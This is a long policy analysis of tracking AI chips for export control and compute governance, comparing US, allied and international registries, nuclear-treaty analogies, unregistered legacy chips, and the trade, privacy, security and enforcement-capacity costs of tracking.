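The United States already has much of what it needs for an export-control registry. Exporters keep shipment records, and the Chip Security Act would allow a registry of exported chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would hold the data.

Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the House, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain export licences for China. Congress could block a licence by joint resolution. A president who favoured the sale could veto the resolution, so the main effect might be delay and publicity.

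American officials can inspect a foreign data centre only if the host government lets them in, as Singapore did in the Megaspeed case. After a breach, BIS can refuse licences or blacklist the owner, and prosecutors can charge anyone they can reach. These penalties are a serious threat to a cloud company that wants next year's Nvidia chips, but less so to a buyer that already has enough chips or can buy from Huawei.

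Scher and Thiergart write that the United States might not need a treaty if export controls preserved its lead and developers protected their models extremely well against theft. The government could then control frontier AI through domestic law, at least in the short term. It would need information about chips inside the United States, which the Chip Security Act does not cover. Other countries would also have to trust the US government's account of what American developers were doing.

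### A registry run by chip-producing allies

Only a few countries have factories that make advanced AI chips, and each of their governments could record what the factories there produce. Companies would report to their own government, which would share the records with its partners.

The closest existing model is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group for military and dual-use goods. Its members agree on common lists, license exports themselves and tell one another about licences they have refused. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that officials from the "Chip 4" (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) and the EU could decide which chips to register, using standard speed tests for AI hardware. The Netherlands, where ASML makes its lithography machines, would take part only through the EU.

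If a company broke the rules, the members could all refuse to sell it chips, design software and manufacturing equipment. This would hurt more than an American ban, because the company could not switch to a supplier in another member country. But each government would still decide whether to join in. Scher and Thiergart also consider a stricter version, in which sales to listed countries would need a licence from an international authority. They doubt such an agreement would survive if a member decided to break it.

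Allies may also suspect that the registry mainly serves American interests. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports a complaint by France's AI Commission that the provisions of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI "contribute to reinforcing American dominance" by slowing development elsewhere. The Match Act is unlikely to ease this suspicion because, according to The Korea Times, it would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

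China would be outside such a registry. The allies could work out roughly how many chips they had sold to Chinese buyers, which is useful for export control. But China would learn nothing about American training, so it would have no more reason than before to limit its own training.

### An international registry

Sastry and colleagues outline a registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger. Auditors would use the ledger to detect diversion and decide who was liable. Foundries, packaging and testing firms, and cloud companies would each document their part of the chain of custody.

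A factory could try to keep some of its chips out of the registry. Sastry and colleagues think this unlikely, because advanced chips are so hard to make that few plants could do it. Inspectors could also put instruments on the manufacturing machines or look for undeclared purchases of materials. To spare small buyers, Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting the reports to certain chips or quantities. Similarly, American businesses must report cash payments above $10,000.

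The paper does not specify who should run the registry, and its authors disagree about which of its measures would be desirable. Before anyone committed to a registry, they would want answers about privacy and about how an oppressive government might misuse the data.

Al Ramiah and colleagues go further because they want a "Pause Button", a system that could stop all AI training above a set amount of computation. One of the eight authors belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for such a halt. Their Global Compute Supply Registry would collect production volumes, technical specifications and sales records from every manufacturer of high-performance AI chips. Inspectors would make regular and surprise visits and check the registry's entries against factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies.

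Three companion measures would cover what this registry leaves out:

- Suppliers would declare sales of essential equipment and materials, such as lithography machines, photomasks and the tools for making high-bandwidth memory. A factory that under-reported its chips would then appear to have bought too much.
- A chain-of-custody record would follow each finished chip, with its owner, location and declared use. Customs officers could seize chips that were not in it.
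- Cloud companies would identify large customers, ask what they planned to train and refuse anyone they could not verify.

The international body would warn governments about suspicious patterns but would not approve or forbid exports itself. Governments could respond by refusing licences, imposing fines or cutting off supplies. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the body might have no formal authority over states, but they also insist that the rules must be binding, because the rewards for breaking a voluntary agreement would be too great. These positions are hard to reconcile, since a state with its own chip factories could ignore a warning and accept the loss of foreign supplies.

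They propose building enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop working once it had used up its licensed amount of computation, and the authority could refuse to renew the licence. But a well-equipped government might be able to defeat a version that relied on a firmware update. Ansari cites an estimate that more secure hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years for enough of it to come into use, a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty most needs are the least mature.

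A non-profit, such as the proposed Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD), could also run a registry. OHGOOD would record chips' makers and owners, as well as who rented chips from cloud companies, and every company would have to name its ultimate owners. The registry would be public by default. If that proved unacceptable, each state could see only the chips on its own territory, or all member states could see everything.

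OHGOOD might also take a refundable deposit from the chip's maker, for example 5 per cent of the price, and pay it back to the registered owner over five years. For a $30,000 chip, the deposit would be $1,500 and each yearly payment $300. An unclaimed payment would be a reason to contact the last known owner, which could help to expose smugglers. The deposit would not deter them, because they can add $15,000 or more to the price of such a chip. Only a few chipmakers would need to cooperate. Inspections would be harder to arrange, because a non-profit could enter a data centre only if the owner agreed or a government gave it the power.

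The main differences between the three arrangements are as follows.

| | United States alone | Chip-producing allies | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Exporters and foreign owners | Chipmakers, toolmakers and their customers, each to its own government | Makers, sellers, owners and cloud companies everywhere |
| Who sees the data | BIS and, in part, Congress | Member governments | The body's staff, and others as the treaty allows |
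| Who inspects | American officials, if the host agrees | National inspectors | International inspectors |
| After a breach | Refused licences, blacklisting, prosecution | Joint refusal to supply | Warning to members, who decide on penalties |
| Weakest point | Chips at home or made elsewhere | No view inside China | A powerful state that refuses inspection |

Governments could combine these arrangements. Ansari summarises a plan by Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, that includes domestic rules tied to computing power, an international AI agency and a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The plan also includes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI.

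### The atomic agency as a model

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty has 191 members, and those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Governments declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks the declarations through inspections, cameras and satellite images.

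Much of this could work for chips. Governments would make the declarations and answer for the companies on their territory, so an international body would not have to deal with every owner directly. Inspectors would look for contradictions between sources. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and uncovered undeclared enrichment plants in Iran in the early 2000s. A chip agency could similarly compare a country's registry entries with its imports, although it could not search for traces of radioactivity.

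The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, and its inspections apply mainly to the rest. That division would not work for chips, because a registry that exempted the leading powers would miss most of them. The United States and China would have to accept the inspections they asked of others.

Enforcement is also a problem. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Enforcement has had mixed results even against North Korea, a much weaker state, which announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and went on to build nuclear weapons.

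Other treaties offer a better model in two respects. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, covers chemicals and factories that also have ordinary industrial uses, as AI chips do. Its members declare relevant facilities every year, and any member can request a surprise inspection of another. If a chip treaty had the same rule, China could request an inspection of a data centre in Virginia, and the United States could request one in Inner Mongolia.

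Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust, as Barnett notes. Scher and Thiergart would adapt one of START's methods by having both sides watch the gates of a data centre to make sure no chips leave unseen. They think this could be ready in less than two years. But unlike missiles, which are large, few and held by armed forces, AI chips number in the millions and belong to companies that can resell them to one another.

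An international body would also take time to set up. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the Eisenhower speech that began serious talks. The IAEA's statute took three more years to negotiate and came into force a year later. At that pace, a chip agency proposed in 2024 would open in 2035.

### What states would gain and lose

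American politicians have mostly asked for information about other countries' chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants "any chip that leaves the United States" to carry a tag showing which country it goes to, Eastland reports. John Moolenaar says the Chip Security Act would protect American industry and limit adversaries' access to computing power, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An American or allied registry could meet both demands without giving foreigners access to American data centres.

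An international registry would give the United States an inspected count of the chips that Chinese factories make, which it cannot easily get otherwise. In return, the United States would have to declare more chips than any other country and probably admit inspectors to some sensitive sites. It might also have to share decisions about sales that it now makes alone. The idea has had some support from industry. Bernabei and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead in creating an international agency to verify the use of computing power.

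China would gain information about American computing power and perhaps a more reliable supply of legal chips. It would have to reveal how many chips its factories make and where hundreds of thousands of smuggled ones have gone. The United States could use those figures against it. Moolenaar's proposed export limit depends on what China can make, so an honest declaration from a Chinese foundry would help American officials calculate the limit. China would have little reason to join unless the treaty restricted the use of such data or guaranteed it some supply.

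Relations between the two governments are also poor. In November 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed espionage allegations involving Nvidia as unfounded and intended to smear Beijing, according to The Korea Times. Foreign inspectors visiting a data centre could easily be accused of espionage too.

Both countries might still benefit from knowing more about each other. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans overestimated the number of Soviet missiles and politicians pressed for a larger arsenal in response. A trustworthy count of chips could prevent a similar mistake. But it could also make a race worse, for example by showing a government that it was further behind than it had thought.

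Countries that import chips have asked mainly for access to them. The UN's AI Advisory Body called for "federated access" to computing power, and an early draft of the UN's Global Digital Compact promised more cooperation on it among developing countries. France, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are building their own AI industries, and Bernabei and colleagues expect that they may be reluctant to join an American-led system that could hold them back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave them further reason for caution in early December 2026, when he said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies.

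The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful technology in exchange for inspections, and a chip treaty could offer a guaranteed supply in exchange for registration. Malaysia or Indonesia, where most advanced chips now need an American licence, might also win an exemption by keeping good records. Without such a benefit, an importing country would take on the paperwork and inspections while other governments got most of the information.

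Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a small number of states that would not comply with a global registry. He suggests starting with the United States and China, each of which could bring in its allies. The two could begin by exchanging the locations of their large AI data centres, which requires much less trust than inspections. This plan would be harder to carry out if more countries became important in AI or fewer of them followed either power.

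### Chips sold before the registry exists

Every arrangement would start with millions of chips that nobody has recorded centrally. Most are not hard to find, because large companies keep them in large data centres. Suppose that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, as it did at the end of 2025, and that the five largest owners declare all of theirs, which is 71 per cent. That leaves 5.8 million. If investigators find 95 per cent of these, the registry still lacks

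5,800,000 × 0.05 = 290,000.

If those chips were in one cluster, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. They would more likely be scattered over many sites, although developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres.

Scher and Thiergart list several ways to look for unregistered chips and estimate how soon each could be in place, assuming very strong political support. National intelligence agencies could use satellites to look for new data centres and power plants within a year, but the images would probably not show whether a building held AI chips or ordinary servers. Governments could also track the hundreds or thousands of people with the skills to build frontier models or advanced chips, because a secret project would need some of them. Tracking these people would take less than a year to set up, and so would inspections to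 count the chips at declared sites.

In the same time, governments could register every data centre that draws more than a megawatt, enough power for about 1,000 H100s, whether or not it holds AI chips. There may be tens of thousands of such sites. Location checks using timed signals would take two to four years to set up.

Barnett argues that governments should begin before they agree on a treaty. A state that refuses inspections today may accept them after a change of government or a serious accident, but once chips have spread to thousands of small owners and hidden sites, they would be difficult to find again even if governments wanted to. States that expected a ban might also buy extra chips in advance and hide them. Barnett therefore recommends that governments look for existing stockpiles now, act against smuggling and encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them.

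The deadline is the weak point in Barnett's case. He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so the argument for acting immediately would have been much the same two years ago and may be the same two years from now. The steps are easier to defend, since most of them would also help enforce export controls.

Recording new chips at the factory is probably the most useful early step, and the United States and Taiwan could begin without waiting for anyone else. Suppose they started in January 2027 and an international body took over their records in January 2030. If the world's stock of computing power tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the unrecorded chips made before 2027 would be at most 1/27 of the total by then, or less than 4 per cent. If the stock only doubled every year, they would be at most an eighth. A gap of that size would hardly matter for overseeing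 developers, but it could still matter for a halt to training, because the unrecorded chips would include all those that exist today, apart from any that had worn out.

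## What tracking costs: trade, privacy, secrecy and security

When governments track chips, they burden the companies that make and own them, other states and their own inspectors. Reliable figures exist for few of these burdens, and the evidence on lost sales is mostly indirect.

### Lost sales and foreign distrust

Buyers who do not want Washington to know where their chips are might choose untracked chips instead. American trade associations have used this argument against the Chip Security Act. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes one association's warning that tracking could make American chip companies "less competitive".

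Sales to China don't show how much tracking would reduce trade. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, Eastland reports, but told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Its sales to Chinese data centres were already close to zero by August, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. No law required tracking at the time, so other causes, chiefly export licensing, must explain most of the decline. The AI Overwatch Act would also keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, with or without tracking.

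Even proposing to track chips seems to have added to Chinese distrust. In July 2025, two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American legislators' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The accusation may also have suited the Chinese government because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

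Buyers in other countries would have trouble finding an untracked substitute. The Chip Security Act would cover exports of all advanced AI chips, so buyers could not avoid tracking by switching from Nvidia to AMD. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, attributes 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huawei's share was small but growing. As long as Chinese buyers pay smugglers well above list price for Nvidia's chips, Huawei probably has few chips to spare for export. If that changes, the trade argument will become stronger.

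Shares in two foreign neoclouds, IREN and Nebius, rose about 9 per cent after Nvidia announced compulsory location checks for such companies, according to *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026). This suggests that investors did not fear lost customers, but it is weak evidence because the shares may have risen for other reasons.

Foreign governments also worry about digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology they depend on. Capacity's *Washington* (2026) raised this objection to the draft licensing rule that the Commerce Department later withdrew. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to their own AI plans, some meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and the rule would have required them to get American permission to carry out those plans. Proving a chip's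 location is a lighter burden than asking permission, so the objection applies only partly to tracking.

Kellerman notes in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the EU has a €43 billion programme to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but that estimates put it on course for only 11.7 per cent. European buyers who object to tracking will therefore probably have to accept it for some years.

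American agencies have already given buyers some reason for suspicion. Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments to Curb Illegal Diversions* reports that they secretly put trackers in high-risk shipments, including Dell and Supermicro servers. An open system with published rules could reduce the need for secret tracking, though investigators would still have reason to hide a tracker in a suspected smuggler's order.

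### Whether tracking could open markets

Supporters of the Chip Security Act expect it to help exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a government unable to track chips must either block sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, and that tracking would allow more sales to trusted countries. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* makes a similar case, citing a BIS approval for foreign data centres that depended on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the intended country. But BIS removed its special approvals for data centres in November 2026, apparently including this one.

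Companies that sell location checks have a financial interest in this argument. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* supports the bill and predicts that location verification will be the main way to comply with it. GeoComply is a location-technology firm and could profit from the demand.

There is little sign so far that verification would also speed up export approvals. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* found nothing in BIS's 2027 budget request about its backlog of licence applications. The CBO expects BIS to refuse more licences under the Chip Security Act. In November BIS extended its licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, even though Nvidia's partners there were reportedly using its location software. BIS could still reward verified owners with faster approvals, but it would need to write that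 into its rules and hire staff to process the applications.

### What the records reveal

A registry entry lists an owner, an address and a date, which can reveal a company's plans. Suppose a rival learned that a developer had installed 50,000 H100s at one site in March. Those chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, so the rival could estimate the size of the next model and when it might be ready. If the developer sold 20,000 chips soon afterwards, the rival might guess that the developer was short of money.

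Similar entries could show a spy or an enemy how much computing power a country's armed forces have and which buildings to target. Because the Chip Security Act covers only exports, this risk would fall on other governments. An allied defence ministry that keeps its cluster off the internet could not use timed signals. It could instead admit an auditor or get a certificate from an American company, but that company would have to control the chips.

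A log of location checks shows roughly where a chip is and when it responded, but not what model it is training or on what data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that chip operators already record each GPU's temperature and power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model. The group argues that a company that accepts this can accept a check that places a chip within about 50 miles.

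The comparison leaves out who receives the data. A company can negotiate with its supplier over monitoring, but it cannot refuse a regulator's lawful demand. The group also says location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Its account is based on the 2025 bill, but the June 2026 version allows a government registry.

Bernabei and colleagues want governments to settle in advance who may verify how chips are used, what they may collect and how they must protect it. They recall that in 2016 Apple resisted an FBI demand for access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court heard the dispute, so it never learned whether it could force Apple to help. A chipmaker might fight a similar demand for data from its chips.

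A registry can reveal less if it doesn't require reports for small numbers of chips. The think tank CNAS, for example, drafted a reporting rule with a minimum of 100 chips. A higher minimum would exempt more universities and small companies, but it would also help smugglers. The smallest vendors in CNAS's smuggling model sell about 200 chips a year, so a minimum of 1,000 would miss them.

A government could publish only national totals and keep individual entries confidential, but this works badly when there are few owners. If two companies own all the chips in a country, each can subtract its own chips from the total and learn how many the other has. For this reason, statistical offices often withhold industry figures when too few companies contribute to them.

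Inspectors do not need to see every entry either. An owner could give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of its chip list, which would hide the entries but expose any later change. Inspectors would choose entry numbers at random, and the owner would reveal only those entries. The chance of finding a false entry would be the same as with an open list. But the regulator could not check whether two owners had listed the same chip, or trace a missing chip to its last holder, which are two of the main reasons for having a registry.

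### Attacks on the tracking system

A central registry would put in one place information that a thief would otherwise have to collect from thousands of companies. Burglars could use it to find warehouses that store chips, and foreign spies could use it to find the most important data centres. Smugglers might gain more by changing the records than by reading them, for instance by marking working chips as scrapped. The operator would therefore need separate backups and a log of changes that no single employee could alter. BIS may not be ready for this, since Representative Kamlager-Dove has criticised the outdated computer systems it had to use.

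A flaw in software that reports chips' locations could expose a great many machines at once, because they all run the same program. An attacker who took over the update system could also send them harmful code. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks can use the identity checks already built into modern GPUs, with no new hardware. This limits the added risk for data centres that already use those features online. A site that keeps its chips offline would take a larger risk by connecting them, and would do better to choose audits.

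A location check does not require a remote shut-off. If the chip's response is late or never arrives, the server can record the failure while the chip keeps computing. To stop the chip, engineers would have to add another mechanism, such as a shutdown command or a licence that the chip needs in order to run.

Buyers may still suspect that location tracking will lead to kill switches, because some supporters want both. Kellerman cites a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for chips that shut down or limit themselves in unauthorised places. Representative Bill Foster's planned licensing bill takes a similar approach. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the act as requiring them. A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later.

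### The capacity of BIS

Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau's enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked to more than double enforcement funding. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* gives the figures for the whole bureau.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
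| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Congress decides the final amounts. The overseas staff has already grown. According to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), only 11 export control officers were abroad in 2025, and BIS's officers made over 1,400 checks on buyers in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. Those checks covered all kinds of controlled goods. If 11 officers made them, each averaged about 127 a year, and at that rate 25 officers could make about 3,200.

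That would be enough to visit the about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, many of which are in the United States or have few AI chips. But if BIS had to visit 20,000 of the sites above one megawatt, 25 officers would need more than six years, even if they checked nothing else.

Automatic checks would reduce travel but produce more leads. At the fault rate assumed earlier, 1,000 out of a million honestly held chips would still not be responding after a month. If whole eight-chip servers failed together, that would be 125 servers. Visiting each one separately would take nearly half of the roughly 265 checks that 25 officers could make in a month. BIS would have to settle most cases by asking for repair records and send an officer only when the answer was suspicious.

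*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends much the same order, with timed signals first and video or site inspections when something looks wrong. Georgetown's CSET also found timed signals more cost-effective than inspections, and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

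### What compliance costs companies

No official estimate covers the full cost to companies. The CBO did not count tracking costs as a new burden on chipmakers that already need export licences, because the government has no duty to grant those licences. It estimated only what companies that need no licence would spend on supplying information, and expected this to stay below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large burden.

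Checking chips' locations with software appears to be cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a system of timed signals would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or less than $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. The estimate probably leaves out much of the work that owners would have to do, such as installing updates and explaining why chips had stopped responding.

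Audits need not be expensive for large owners either. Suppose an auditor costs $240,000 a year, the average the CBO assumes for BIS staff, and can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumed. Checking a sample of 300 chips from a fleet of 10,000 would then cost $72,000, or about $7 for each chip in the fleet. The fleet would cost $300 million at $30,000 a chip. A company with only 300 chips would need almost as large a sample and would pay up to $240 per chip. It would also have fewer lawyers to interpret the rules. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) warns that the Commerce Department has been engaging less with industry while it concentrates on enforcement.

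### Hoefer's critique

Soon after the Chip Security Act was introduced, Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the Act would do more harm than good. He called real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale" because chips sit inside servers, often in data centres with several layers of owners and operators. Within months, Nvidia had built its location software, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Hoefer seems to have been too pessimistic about newer chips with cooperative owners, but he may still be right about tracking millions of chips when some owners want to cheat.

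He also wrote that a chip's location means little by itself, since a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Chinese companies do rent chips across South-East Asia, and BIS had to write a separate rule for this.

Hoefer also objected that tracking would create security weaknesses and that owners could send location signals through proxies, which are computers that relay messages. A proxy does not defeat a timed check, because the relay adds a delay that makes the chip look farther away. To fool the check, someone would have to extract the chip's secret key and put a device that uses it near the server. Hoefer's broader warning about security weaknesses is harder to dismiss, because Nvidia's software is only about a year old.

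Hoefer's third objection was that honest companies would bear the burden while smugglers carried on. Honest owners would indeed have to explain every fault, and a smuggler could unplug the chips. He preferred better customer vetting, closer supervision of resellers, monitoring of cloud companies and diplomacy with allies. But in the Supermicro case the defendants allegedly got past vetting with forged documents and past audits with dummy servers. C4ADS (2026), a research group, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and South-East Asian intermediaries. These failures weaken the case for relying on vetting alone, though they do not prove that location checks would have worked.

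Whether tracking is worth the burden also depends on how much smuggling there is. In October 2026, Nvidia said the diversion found by the authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If smuggling is that limited, even a modest burden on honest buyers would be hard to justify. But Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips, including those never detected, made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

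### Power over other people's computing

Kellerman objects most strongly to the power that tracking and remote shut-off would give the United States. Location data alone would give it some of that power. Under the withdrawn draft rule, for example, officials could have used a registry to see which foreign buyers were close to the size at which Washington might demand investment, and how much each depended on its next shipment. A government with a domestic chip registry could also pass one company's plans to a rival it favoured, or repeatedly inspect a company whose owner had criticised it.

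A private operator might also be tempted to misuse the data. A chipmaker that ran the location checks could see how quickly each customer was expanding while it sold chips to that customer's competitors. Leaving the data with companies would not keep it from the government either. Kellerman notes that officials could subpoena it.

The safeguards proposed so far mostly limit what the operator collects and when it must share it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants companies to run the checks themselves and Congress to receive unclassified reports. Bernabei and colleagues would let a regulator collect only what it needs to confirm that developers are using chips for their stated purpose, and never training data. A law could also restrict the registry to named purposes, such as investigating diversion, and require a record of every search for an outside auditor to review. That should deter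 officials from looking up companies without good reason, but it would not stop a government willing to change the law.

Governments could split the key to an encrypted international registry. If the United States and China each held half, neither could read an entry alone, but either could block an inspection by withholding its half.
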